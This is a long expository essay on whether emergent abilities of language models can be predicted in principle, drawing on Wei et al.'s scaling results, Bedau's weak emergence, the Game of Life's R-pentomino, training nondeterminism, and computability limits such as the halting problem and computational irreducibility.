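# Which Kinds of Emergent AI Behaviour Can Be Predicted in Principle

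## What "emergent" and "predictable in principle" mean

An emergent property is one that a system of many interacting parts has but none of the parts has alone. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. The term dates from the nineteenth century, and philosophers, physicists and biologists have long used it. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the term usually comes with the further claim that AI systems gain abilities or habits nobody could have predicted.

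Researchers can learn what an AI system will do through component analysis or monitoring. Component analysis means forecasting a behaviour from what is known about the components (the training data, the design, smaller models of the same kind, the internal circuits) without first running the full system. Monitoring means running the system and measuring its behaviour during training, before release or in use. People call behaviour "emergent" when no one forecast it, whether or not anyone could have, so the term doesn't distinguish behaviour that component analysis could have predicted from behaviour that only monitoring could reveal.

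A much-cited case is three-digit addition. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and its size is the number of adjustable values inside it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite test scores of 1 percent correct for a model with 6 billion values, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the two smaller models' scores, with size on the usual logarithmic scale, would have predicted a little above 30 percent for the largest model. With size on an ordinary scale, the same method gives an impossible 170 percent.

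### How a network gets its abilities

Such a model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its adjustable values, called weights or parameters, start as random numbers. A training program feeds a batch of text through the network, computes how far the predictions were from the real next words, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The average error is called the loss, or the pretraining loss when the network is a language model learning from its initial, general text.

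A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at some step in training. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head is a small component that carries information to each position in a text from other positions relevant to it.

Nobody writes the resulting abilities into the program. Programmers specify how the network learns but never enter facts such as that apples grow on trees, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The network's loss is nevertheless easy to forecast. It falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power, and researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this fall. Some scaling laws instead relate size, data or computing power to performance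 on tasks. Individual abilities often change much less smoothly than the loss.

### Three claims under one word

Most of the current debate uses the definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper collects tests on which scores stay near chance as training compute grows, sometimes over several orders of magnitude, and then rise well above chance. For each test it records the onset, the model size at which the ability first appears. (The word can also refer to an amount of data or a training step.) The onset is 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for the four- and five-digit versions. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 percent, which presumably counts as above chance because guessing a sum almost never succeeds.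 Requiring enough accuracy for practical use would have put the onset at a larger model size.

Unpredictability is part of what "emergent" means in this context. Wei and colleagues infer from their definition that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". CSET noted that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover professional basketball players' skills, since the players lacked them at age five. The unpredictability is also narrow. When small models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, but another measurement of the same models might still have made the jump predictable. There is a separate dispute over whether the scoring itself produces the jumps.

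The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed, as Wei and colleagues stress. In one experiment, extra training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, but another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Their most instructive example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change, so the developers had been wrong about what was needed.

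A jump can also happen within a single training run, while model size stays constant. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) discusses the best-known example, grokking, which researchers at OpenAI reported and named in 2022. Their networks memorised the training examples long before accuracy on held-out examples rose from chance towards 100%. Predicting such a jump means naming the training step at which it will happen, and scores by model size don't directly help with that.

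The remaining claim is that a model showed a behaviour nobody had trained it for. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found two readings of this claim that people rarely distinguish. Either the training data contained nothing that could have taught the behaviour, or it did and the developers were unaware. They knew of no evidence for any case of the first kind, since proving one would require a method for tracing a model's output back to everything relevant in its training text. They thought the second kind unremarkable. ChatGPT, for example, produced plausible-looking but often illegal chess moves, and the web is full of chess transcripts. They remark that training a language model is then a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. Their scepticism is about where abilities come from. Even if it is justified, developers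 who do not know what is in their data cannot forecast behaviour from it.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes the popular sense of emergence as the sudden display, on scaling up, of capabilities that nobody explicitly taught. This combines suddenness with the absence of explicit training. Wei and colleagues do something similar when they add that their tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that they were not explicitly included in pretraining. But either property can easily occur without the other. A network that groks improves suddenly on the very task its developers trained it to do, and a behaviour that nobody trained for may develop gradually.

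### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Philosophers worried about a different problem, which is how emergent phenomena can depend on underlying processes and yet be somehow autonomous from them. Bedau (1997) treats dependence and autonomy as the two hallmarks of emergence in *Weak Emergence*. A tornado, for example, consists only of air and water molecules, yet it behaves as one thing with a pattern of its own. The two hallmarks seem close to contradictory, and in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau distinguishes three notions of emergence by how each one reconciles them.

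In the most permissive sense, called nominal emergence, a property is emergent if wholes can have it and their parts cannot. Being a circle qualifies, because a circle consists of points and a point has no shape. But Bedau calls this property merely resultant, because anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a given point can immediately derive that the figure is a circle. Every ability of a neural network is nominally emergent, since no single weight can, for example, add numbers, so the label is no help in forecasting which abilities a network will have.

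A cellular automaton shows the same thing in a system that changes over time. It is a row or grid of cells that all update together, in steps, by a fixed rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. In the simplest family, the cells are in a row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends on itself and the cell on either side. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000. The next states for those patterns, written in that order, make an eight-digit binary number that names the rule. Rule 128 is 10000000 in binary, so a cell will be 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. A block of 1s surrounded by 0s therefore loses one cell at each end per step. If it starts with *n* cells, it has *n* − 2*t* left after *t* steps, until none remain, so we can calculate that a block of 101 cells is gone at step 51 without running the automaton.

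Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it follows from the micro facts, but only by simulation, which means stepping through every change of the parts in turn. The micro facts are the full state of the parts, the rule by which they change, and everything that enters from outside, including accidents. Bedau's definition does not depend on surprise. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, instead calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles, so it could stop being emergent once people got used to it.

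Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. For Bedau, a strongly emergent phenomenon has causal powers that no combination of its parts' powers explains. Bedau found no sign that science needs the notion. Philosophers writing about it in the 1990s kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about twenty-five years old. Chalmers accepts consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence.

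### Why a trained network is no evidence of strong emergence

C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of the strong view in 1925. In the passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he says that the properties of the whole cannot, "even in theory", be deduced from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. A neural network is a very poor candidate for this kind of emergence. Its parts are multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, which give the same results whatever they are combined with. Its developers have the code and every weight. Given an input and any random numbers used in choosing the words, the output follows from a finite series of calculations that a person could do on paper with enough time. Chalmers lists networks of this type among the systems whose high-level properties are deducible, "perhaps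 with great difficulty", from the low-level ones.

Two runs with identical micro facts and different results would at least be suggestive evidence on the other side. People sometimes seem to see this when a chatbot gives different answers to the same question even with the random choice of words switched off. Yet in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a test that multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor got the same bits every time. The main cause of the varying answers, according to a passage that the software developer Willison quotes from the article, is server load. The number of requests that a server handles together keeps changing, which changes the details of the arithmetic.

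In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of programs that learn to manage an investment portfolio, repeated training runs with the same configuration, seed and device ended with excess returns anywhere from −83.1 to +306.7 percent. That spread is 70 percent of the range across 100 different seeds. The initial weights were identical to the last bit, but the processor did its sums in different orders, and because computers round, (*a* + *b*) + *c* need not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*). Such small differences can grow. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion can matter as much as replacing all of them.

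The order of the sums is one more micro fact, and when engineers hold it constant, the unexplained differences between runs disappear. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), training each model twice under fully fixed conditions gave exactly the same weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports exact reproductions of seven models, one of them commercial, and warns that a match is not guaranteed across different processors or software versions. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a whole training run built so that an auditor can replay any step on a single device. The code and seed are therefore only part of the micro facts, and an ordinary training run does not record the rest.

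Havlík draws a stronger conclusion, that networks have "genuine emergent properties" and that the abilities of the whole cannot be derived analytically from the behaviour of the neurons. But Havlík also grants that a network with fixed weights is deterministic, and uses Bedau's test for weak emergence. The argument also relies on nobody having an analytical method, which doesn't show that none exists. A forecast of a network's behaviour doesn't need to settle whether the network could be conscious.

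### Emergence as a new description

Krakauer and colleagues object to the AI usage on different grounds. In physics, they argue, emergence means that a system has become describable in a new and smaller set of terms. Following a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, whereas fluid dynamics ignores the molecules and predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Moving from molecules to bulk quantities is an example of coarse-graining, which groups many detailed states into one. They would reserve "emergence" in language models for cases where a model succeeds at a task because of new coarse-grained representations inside the network.

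A sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program that lacks its last component fails, and it works once someone adds the component, but no new level of description appears. The standard is also harder for a network to meet than for a crystal. Nobody trained quartz to produce a voltage under pressure, whereas training adjusts each of a network's weights individually to fit a vast body of human text, and a large enough network might just absorb the detail. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and turned out to encode the board. They are hesitant even about this one, because another study described the encoding as a large bag of heuristics and the evidence that it drives the choice of moves was weak.

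Krakauer and colleagues criticised the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) for missing the point, and a later revision adopted their proposed standard. The survey also reports that the 2022 definition is still the most used, and that most of the 137 abilities catalogued under it have not been tested against the stricter standard.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, would call behaviour emergent only if the parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. For example, knowing the result of one coin toss doesn't help you work out whether it differs from a second, but knowing both results settles it. The test is precise, but this example passes it and is trivial to predict. Chalmers had already used the same logical function to illustrate what people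 do not mean by emergence. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty and says nobody has established that unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for it.

The word "emergent" can have opposite implications for forecasting, depending on the definition. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if extrapolation from smaller models fails to predict it. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a compact description can predict behaviour without the weights, so finding it would help a forecaster.

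### The four parts of a prediction claim

Anyone who claims that an AI behaviour is predictable in principle needs to specify what the forecaster knows beforehand, what the forecast is about, how precise it has to be, and how much computation it may use.

Three-digit addition shows how much each of these matters. Nobody would have predicted the large model's score of 80 percent from the scores of the two smaller models alone. Anyone with the finished large model's weights can work out its answer to every sum, but only by running it. It is easy to predict that some larger model will add better than a small one, harder to predict the size at which scores pass 50 percent, and harder still to predict whether a particular training run will have learned 347 + 285 by a particular checkpoint. The straight-line estimate of about 30 percent was far too low, but it correctly predicted that the score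 would rise. Predictions also differ in how much computation they take. Replaying a training step gives the next weights exactly but takes at least as much arithmetic as the original step, whereas the formula for rule 128 takes one multiplication and one subtraction however many steps it skips.

Predicting an ability includes knowing beforehand what to forecast. Rogers and Luccioni discuss a contrast that Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, drew between tasks where one can extrapolate from models a thousand times smaller and tasks where one can't extrapolate even from models half the size. The thousandfold success came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers had picked the test in advance and tuned their methods for predictable scaling. The failures came from a large collection of tests that no one had planned for in that way. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the preparation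 rather than the abilities.

A behaviour is predictable in principle from given facts if a sufficiently precise derivation exists within a given limit on computation, whether or not anyone has found it. Bedau makes a similar point about weak emergence, arguing that the discovery of a shortcut would change which properties people believe to be weakly emergent but leave the properties themselves unchanged. Failed forecasts are therefore primarily evidence about forecasters. With no limit on computation, the question is trivial for a neural network, because someone who has all the micro facts can run a copy. It is nontrivial only when the forecaster lacks some of the micro facts or has less computing power than the system itself uses.

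## Outcomes that can be derived only by simulation

Bedau (1997) defined a property of a whole as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the micro facts, but only by simulation. In 2003, Bedau limited the core definition to locally reducible systems. Such a system consists entirely of its parts, and its properties depend only on the parts' states and arrangement. An explicit rule determines each part's next state from its own current state and those of its neighbours. Because a part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, someone who knows how it behaves alone, or in a few simple settings, may still not know how it behaves in a complicated one.

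Simulating every step of such a system always gives the right answer, so an outcome is weakly emergent only if no quicker method exists. The work of simulation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps predicted, whereas the work of applying a formula hardly grows at all. For example, the shrinking of a block of 1s under rule 128 is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives the block's length at any step.

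### The R-pentomino

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on an unlimited square grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. The R-pentomino, which Conway found in 1969, has five live cells: a central cell and its neighbours above, below, to the left and to the upper right.

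The first step is easy to work out by hand. The central cell has four live neighbours and dies, the other four survive, and the two dead cells at the left-hand corners come alive, which makes six live cells. OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the next counts as 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11 and 18, after which the pattern shrinks to 11. There is no obvious way to tell from the rule or these counts whether the pattern will grow forever.

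LifeWiki's page *R-pentomino* traces the history of this pattern in Conway's Game of Life. By step 40, part of the pattern has shrunk to two clusters, each of which would have become a small, familiar arrangement on its own. Instead, they react with each other and produce a large cloud of new growth. An observer who knew only how each cluster develops alone would have predicted the wrong outcome.

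The pattern settles at step 1,103, with 116 live cells. They form eight blocks, six gliders, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf and a ship. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, a blinker switches between two positions, and the other objects never change. Bedau describes the end state as still objects and blinkers within a region of 51 by 109 cells, but this omits the gliders. Because the gliders keep moving away, the area the live cells span keeps growing while their number stays at 116.

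Bedau contrasts the Game of Life with another rule on the same grid, under which live cells never die and any dead cell with a live neighbour comes alive. A single live cell then grows into a square with sides of 2*t* + 1 cells after *t* steps, so we can calculate without a simulation that there will be 4,870,849 live cells after 1,103 steps.

Even the R-pentomino needs to be simulated only up to step 1,103. Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture*, a textbook chapter, explains that everything left is then stable, oscillates, or is a glider that will never hit anything. Anyone who has reached that step can therefore say, without simulating further, that there will be 116 live cells at step one million.

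Bedau knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to settle the R-pentomino's fate, and adds that there may not be one. The claim rests on experience with the Game of Life, in which nobody has found a shortcut. Bedau also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees. Some properties have a shortcut in principle but need simulation in practice, and others would need a simulation that is infeasible or infinite.

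### What an observer who knew everything could predict

Bedau holds that anyone who knows all the micro facts about a system can predict its weakly emergent outcomes with complete certainty by simulating it. Earlier philosophers such as Broad defined emergent outcomes as unpredictable in principle, even for an observer with all the micro facts, and Bedau says that weak emergence departs from the letter of these older definitions. Even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being that calculates far faster than any human, would have to simulate the system.

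Bedau thinks that weak emergence nevertheless keeps the spirit of the older view. If a system is open to outside influences, an observer would need to know all of them in advance to predict its behaviour, which is possible only "in principle". If it is closed and deterministic, the observer can predict the outcome only by watching it unfold step by step in a simulation. This still seems to count as prediction, though some would disagree, because a simulation that finishes before the real process does is a forecast by any ordinary standard, even if it takes a lot of computation.

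Weakly emergent behaviour can also be easy to forecast without simulating the case at hand. Bedau changes the Game of Life so that a live cell survives only with exactly three live neighbours. Every starting pattern then quickly collapses into a few still objects and blinkers. If birth and survival both require exactly two live neighbours, almost every starting pattern spreads without end. An observer can learn these laws with a little experimenting and then predict the general outcome for patterns that nobody has run, but must simulate a pattern to find out which still objects remain and where.

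Bedau counts even the general outcome as weakly emergent, because people learned the laws by watching, just as they learned that a rock can break a window. For him, a derivation is an exact and certain inference from the micro facts, so a generalisation from experience does not qualify, however reliable it is. A property can therefore be weakly emergent and still predictable enough for any practical purpose.

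One of Bedau's own experiments tested such a forecast in a model by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simulated agents search for resources and pass on their genes with random mutations. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, the gene pool changed from order to disorder at rates of roughly one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and populations did best just below this transition. The proposed explanation was that these rates balance the need to keep good genes against the need to try new ones. If so, mutation rates that could evolve should move towards the transition, and they did. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes, so that there was nothing worth keeping. The average mutation rate rose sharply, as the hypothesis implied, and later fell back. Bedau regards these dynamics as weakly emergent, yet a hypothesis about the whole population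 correctly predicted their direction.

### Whether the definition describes only our knowledge

*Strengthening Weak Emergence*, by Berenstain, describes an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who argues that Bedau has identified a limit on what we can work out rather than a distinctive feature of the world. Bedau agrees that a glider is nothing more than live and dead cells, and Wilson thinks that anything that reduces to its parts in this way is not metaphysically emergent. In Wilson's view, the striking patterns in such systems don't change this, because the presence of a pattern doesn't show that it has any causal independence. On Berenstain's reading, Wilson and the modeller Joshua Epstein both assume that strong emergence is the only alternative to reduction. Epstein described strong emergence as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the levels.

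Bedau replies that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows them. Berenstain defends this by comparing it to the definition of irrational numbers as those that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers. That definition mentions something people can't do, but it describes the numbers. Similarly, Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the natural numbers doesn't depend on human intelligence, because no observer of any kind could pair them off. Berenstain argues that when mathematics alone establishes a limit for all possible observers, a fact about the world probably explains it. This argument works for limits that have been proved, as Cantor's was, but there is no proof that the R-pentomino's outcome can be derived only by simulation.

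Bedau concedes that the autonomy of an emergent pattern is sometimes merely epistemological. One example is a messy pattern in the Game of Life that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation for this stream of gliders is the separate history of each cell. A glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, can produce the same stream. But many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and any of them would have produced gliders just as regularly. Bedau takes this regularity to be an objective feature of the world that a list of cell histories leaves out.

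Random clutter can be derivable only by simulation, so Berenstain proposes calling a state weakly emergent only if it is also compressible, meaning it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. The objects the R-pentomino leaves in the 51-by-109 region easily meet this condition. A cell-by-cell list takes 5,559 bits. A list of the nineteen objects takes roughly 320 bits, about 17 for the type, orientation and position of each, plus a short key to the shapes.

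However, the amendment excludes random-looking states only when the starting state was complicated. To make compressibility objective, Berenstain measures it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the state. A very short program can contain the Game of Life's rule, the R-pentomino and the instruction to run for 500 steps, so by this measure the clutter at step 500 is highly compressible too.

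Little of this affects forecasting. Wilson's objection is about what kind of thing a pattern is. If there is no shortcut to an outcome, forecasters have to simulate it whichever view is right. It matters much more to them whether no shortcut exists or people just haven't found one.

### A training run is its own simulation

Applying the definition to a neural network first requires specifying the micro facts, which for a training run correspond closely to those of a cellular automaton.

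| Micro facts | Game of Life | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Live and dead cells at step 0 | Initial weights, and any running averages that the update rule keeps |
| Rule of change | Birth and survival rule | Formula that turns the error on a batch into a change in every weight |
| What enters from outside | Nothing | Training data, in the exact order and grouping of the batches |
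| Accidents | None | Random choices during training, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding |

The comparison with the Game of Life is imperfect because a cell responds only to itself and its eight neighbours, whereas the change in one weight of a network can depend on nearly all the others. But a computer calculates that change through many small operations, each with only a few numbers as inputs, so the network is locally reducible at the level of those operations.

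Each training step computes *w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *r*ₜ), where *U* is the update rule, *w*ₜ stands for all the weights (with any running averages) at step *t*, *b*ₜ for the batch of data and *r*ₜ for the accidents. To derive the final weights, one applies *U* to the initial weights, then to the result, and so on until the last batch, exactly as the training program does. A complete simulation of a training run is therefore the same calculation as the run itself, whereas a computer model of a storm is not a storm. Havlík prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" for neural networks because the only way to find out their properties is to make them occur.

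Some training has a shortcut, meaning a formula that gives the result without computing every step. For example, a model might have a single weight *w* and a loss of ½(*w* − *a*)², where *a* is the best value. Each step moves the weight by a fraction *η* of its distance from *a*, so after *t* steps the remaining distance is (1 − *η*)ᵗ times the original. With *η* = 0.1, about half a percent is left after 50 steps. In a large network, the best direction for each weight keeps changing as the other weights change, and nobody has a general formula of this kind. As with the R-pentomino, the lack of a known formula is evidence that no shortcut exists, but not proof. A shortcut may also exist for only some properties of a run. A formula might give the final loss to two decimal places even if the exact final weights required the full calculation.

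Training a smaller model provides evidence about a larger one but does not simulate it. A network with 6 billion weights has no counterpart for most of the weights in a network with 175 billion, and no step of its training reproduces a step of the larger run. A forecaster who extrapolates from the smaller model's results relies on a regularity in earlier cases, which Bedau distinguishes from a derivation. Running the first tenth of the larger model's training simulates that tenth but provides only evidence about the rest.

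Cellular automata show that such evidence can be excellent or worthless. Someone who tried a few dozen patterns under the rule that makes survival harder would correctly predict that the next one will collapse. In the ordinary Game of Life, every pattern of up to five cells joined edge to edge settles within 10 steps except the R-pentomino, according to LifeWiki. Someone who had tried all the others and expected the R-pentomino to settle as quickly would have been wrong by more than a thousand steps. A forecaster can't determine from the definition of weak emergence which of these cases a particular ability resembles.

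### Running the finished model

Forecasting what a finished model will do with an input is a different problem from forecasting what training will produce. The micro facts are the final weights, the input text, any random numbers used to choose words, and the order of the arithmetic. The simulation also takes far less computation than simulating training, which runs the network on all the training text and works out corrections as well. Answering a question takes roughly one pass through the network for each piece of text in the answer.

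Bedau allows a property to be weakly emergent relative to one set of micro facts but not another, and the ability to add could be an example. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so someone with the finished model could check whether it adds every pair correctly by running all of them. Someone who found a mechanism in the weights that adds digit by digit and carries correctly could conclude that it does without running any. The ability would then not be weakly emergent relative to the finished weights, but it might still be weakly emergent relative to the initial weights and the data, if the only way to find out that the mechanism would form were to run the training.

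A model in public use is an open system, because its users decide what enters it. A developer can run the model on any given question but doesn't know beforehand which questions people will ask or what documents they will supply, and more computing power does not provide that information.

### Havlík's argument that the abilities must be emergent

Havlík argues that language models' abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology. The argument begins with nonlinearity. If every layer of a network only computed weighted sums of its inputs, the layers would collapse into a single one and the network could not learn complicated patterns. Nonlinear layers avoid this but make the network very sensitive to small changes. According to Havlík, nobody can derive the abilities analytically from the neurons, work back from the abilities to the neurons, or work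 forward from the training data to the abilities, so the abilities become known only when training produces them.

Havlík also rejects definitions of emergence that rely on model size. If developers had only ever built very large models, those models would have the same abilities for the same reasons, but nobody could call the abilities emergent by comparison with small models. This is a fair criticism of the usual definition as an account of where abilities come from. Forecasters, however, would lose evidence without the small models.

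Havlík concludes that the abilities "must be emergent" because the neurons jointly produce properties that none of them has alone. This is nominal emergence, which a circle also has. Havlík applies Bedau's stricter test for weak emergence more cautiously, writing that one could "hypothetically" assume a similar principle for neural networks. This makes weak emergence plausible, but only by analogy.

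Sensitivity to initial weights also does not show that a model's abilities are unpredictable. If a tiny change to one initial weight can matter as much as a new seed, the exact outcome of a run is very hard to forecast, but we would still need to know how much a new seed affects those abilities. If a hundred seeds all produced models that add equally well, the sensitivity would not affect a forecast of how well a model adds.

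### Wolfram's small learning systems

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram builds learning systems small enough to draw in full. He replaces the neural network with a grid in which every position, at every step, uses one of two cellular automaton rules. A search program flips one of these choices at random and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. In one test, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded easily, and different random flips led to different solutions, most of which had no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the search usually missed it.

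In a harder test, the grid had to learn a numerical function from examples, and one search made 50,000 random changes. Repeating the search gave a different arrangement of rules each time, but almost all computed the function accurately. After watching a few searches, a forecaster could have predicted that the next one would succeed, but not which arrangement it would find.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. In his view, this is possible because computational irreducibility, the lack of any quicker route to a process's outcome, makes such computations plentiful and varied. He therefore expects only "limited pockets" in which shortcuts exist, and no general mathematical science of machine learning. The experiments only weakly support so broad a claim. The grids are tiny, the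 search method is not the one used to train language models, and a mechanism may exist even if nobody can see it in a picture. The searches almost always succeeded in learning the function, and a forecaster could use that regularity without understanding any of the solutions.

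## Whether results about computation make AI behaviour unpredictable

No shortcut is known for the R-pentomino, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Some writers have therefore turned to the theory of computation to argue that certain behaviour is unpredictable in principle. They rely mainly on the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. The halting problem and Rice's theorem set proven limits, but only on methods that must work for every program. Irreducibility is a much broader claim, and nobody has proved it.

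### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Both theorems concern Turing machines, idealised computers that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and changes its internal state, following a fixed table of rules. It halts if it enters a final state, and otherwise runs forever. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary program can.

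The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever halt on that input. No single program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a program, V, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs V on D's own code, then runs forever if V outputs "halts" and halts if V outputs "runs forever". V would be wrong about D, so V cannot exist. This doesn't rule out methods that work in many cases. For example, a program that counts down from a million and stops at zero will clearly halt.

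Rice's theorem extends the limit to every question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, except questions that have the same answer for every program. For example, no general method can tell whether a Turing machine squares its input, although *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) adds that "for specific machines it may be possible". The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as how many internal states it has.

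Neither theorem gives monitoring an advantage over component analysis. A question is undecidable if no single method answers it correctly in every case, and running the system is one of the methods that fail. Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but someone who has watched it run for a billion steps still doesn't know whether it will halt later. Likewise, tests of whether a program squares its input cover only the inputs that people try.

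The theorems also apply outside ordinary computers. A system is universal if, from a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Rule 110, which belongs to the same simple family as rule 128, is universal. The Game of Life is too, so no method can determine the eventual fate of every starting pattern in it. But people have found the fate of one starting pattern, the R-pentomino, by running it for 1,103 steps.

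### What computational irreducibility would guarantee

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) points out that Wolfram neither specifies how to count the steps nor gives a formal proof. Wolfram sorts the 256 simplest automata by whether they become uniform, repeat a simple cycle, look random, or mix order and randomness, and claims that only simulation can predict the random-looking and mixed ones. This claim rests on a conjecture that every process that doesn't become constant or repetitive is universal, but researchers have shown very few automata to be universal.

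A random appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a random-looking automaton is rule 90, under which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Yet rule 90 has an exact shortcut. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells that many places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so a forecaster can find its state with one comparison instead of simulating every step.

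Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several possible meanings of irreducibility. If it means that the halting problem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for every starting pattern. Forecasters could still have many methods that each work for a broad group of patterns.

Irreducibility could instead mean that no faster method exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi tests this idea on a population that starts with one bacterium. Every bacterium divides in two each generation, and none die. A program can find the population after *n* generations by adding the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions. It can also double the total once per generation, in *n* steps, or compute 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, in a number of steps roughly proportional to log *n*.

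| Method | Steps for 10 generations | Steps for 20 | Steps for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each new bacterium | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1,073,741,823 |
| Double once per generation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Compute 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Even without the formula 2ⁿ, we could predict the size of a doubling bacterial population by doubling the count each generation, which is much faster than adding individual bacteria. Some readers of Wolfram take irreducibility to mean that no such formula exists, but a process without one can still have a shortcut.

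A stricter definition, by Zwirn and Delahaye, requires among other things that no other method's running time grows more slowly as *n* increases. But growth rates leave out constant factors. A wasteful doubling program that took 100 steps per generation would have the same growth rate as the ordinary program, even though the ordinary program could predict the wasteful one's result a hundred times faster. Over nine generations, even adding bacteria one at a time would be faster, taking 511 steps compared with the wasteful program's 900. The definition therefore guarantees little about any limited period.

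Other authors call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which roughly means that every known exact method is too slow to use on large cases. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that 100 towns would take 10⁶² centuries even if every atom in the universe were a processor. That figure presumably assumes trying every route, because better programs have found exact answers for thousands of towns. This kind of irreducibility could still prevent exact prediction within a realistic time, but it doesn't apply to approximate answers, and good approximate routes are easy to find, even for an amoeba. Some irreducible automata also become predictable when described in less detail.

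Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. The argument is convincing, but it does not show that good approximate forecasts exist. For the R-pentomino, someone would still have to find a way to estimate the settling time without running the pattern.

### The dilemma for computational emergence

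The quality of real forecasts is a matter of degree. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. It is the squared difference between each outcome's forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), summed over the possible outcomes for each day and averaged over the days. Over ten rainy days, a forecaster who is certain of rain every day scores 0, the best possible, and one who is certain of sunshine scores 2, the worst. One who picks the right outcome on six days, always with 60 percent confidence, scores 0.48. The same picks with 90 percent confidence score 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 for always saying 50 percent.

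This creates a dilemma for Bedau and others who define emergence by the need for simulation. If they require perfectly precise predictions, every natural system counts as emergent, since nobody can predict any of them in every detail. If they accept approximate forecasts, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to make them.

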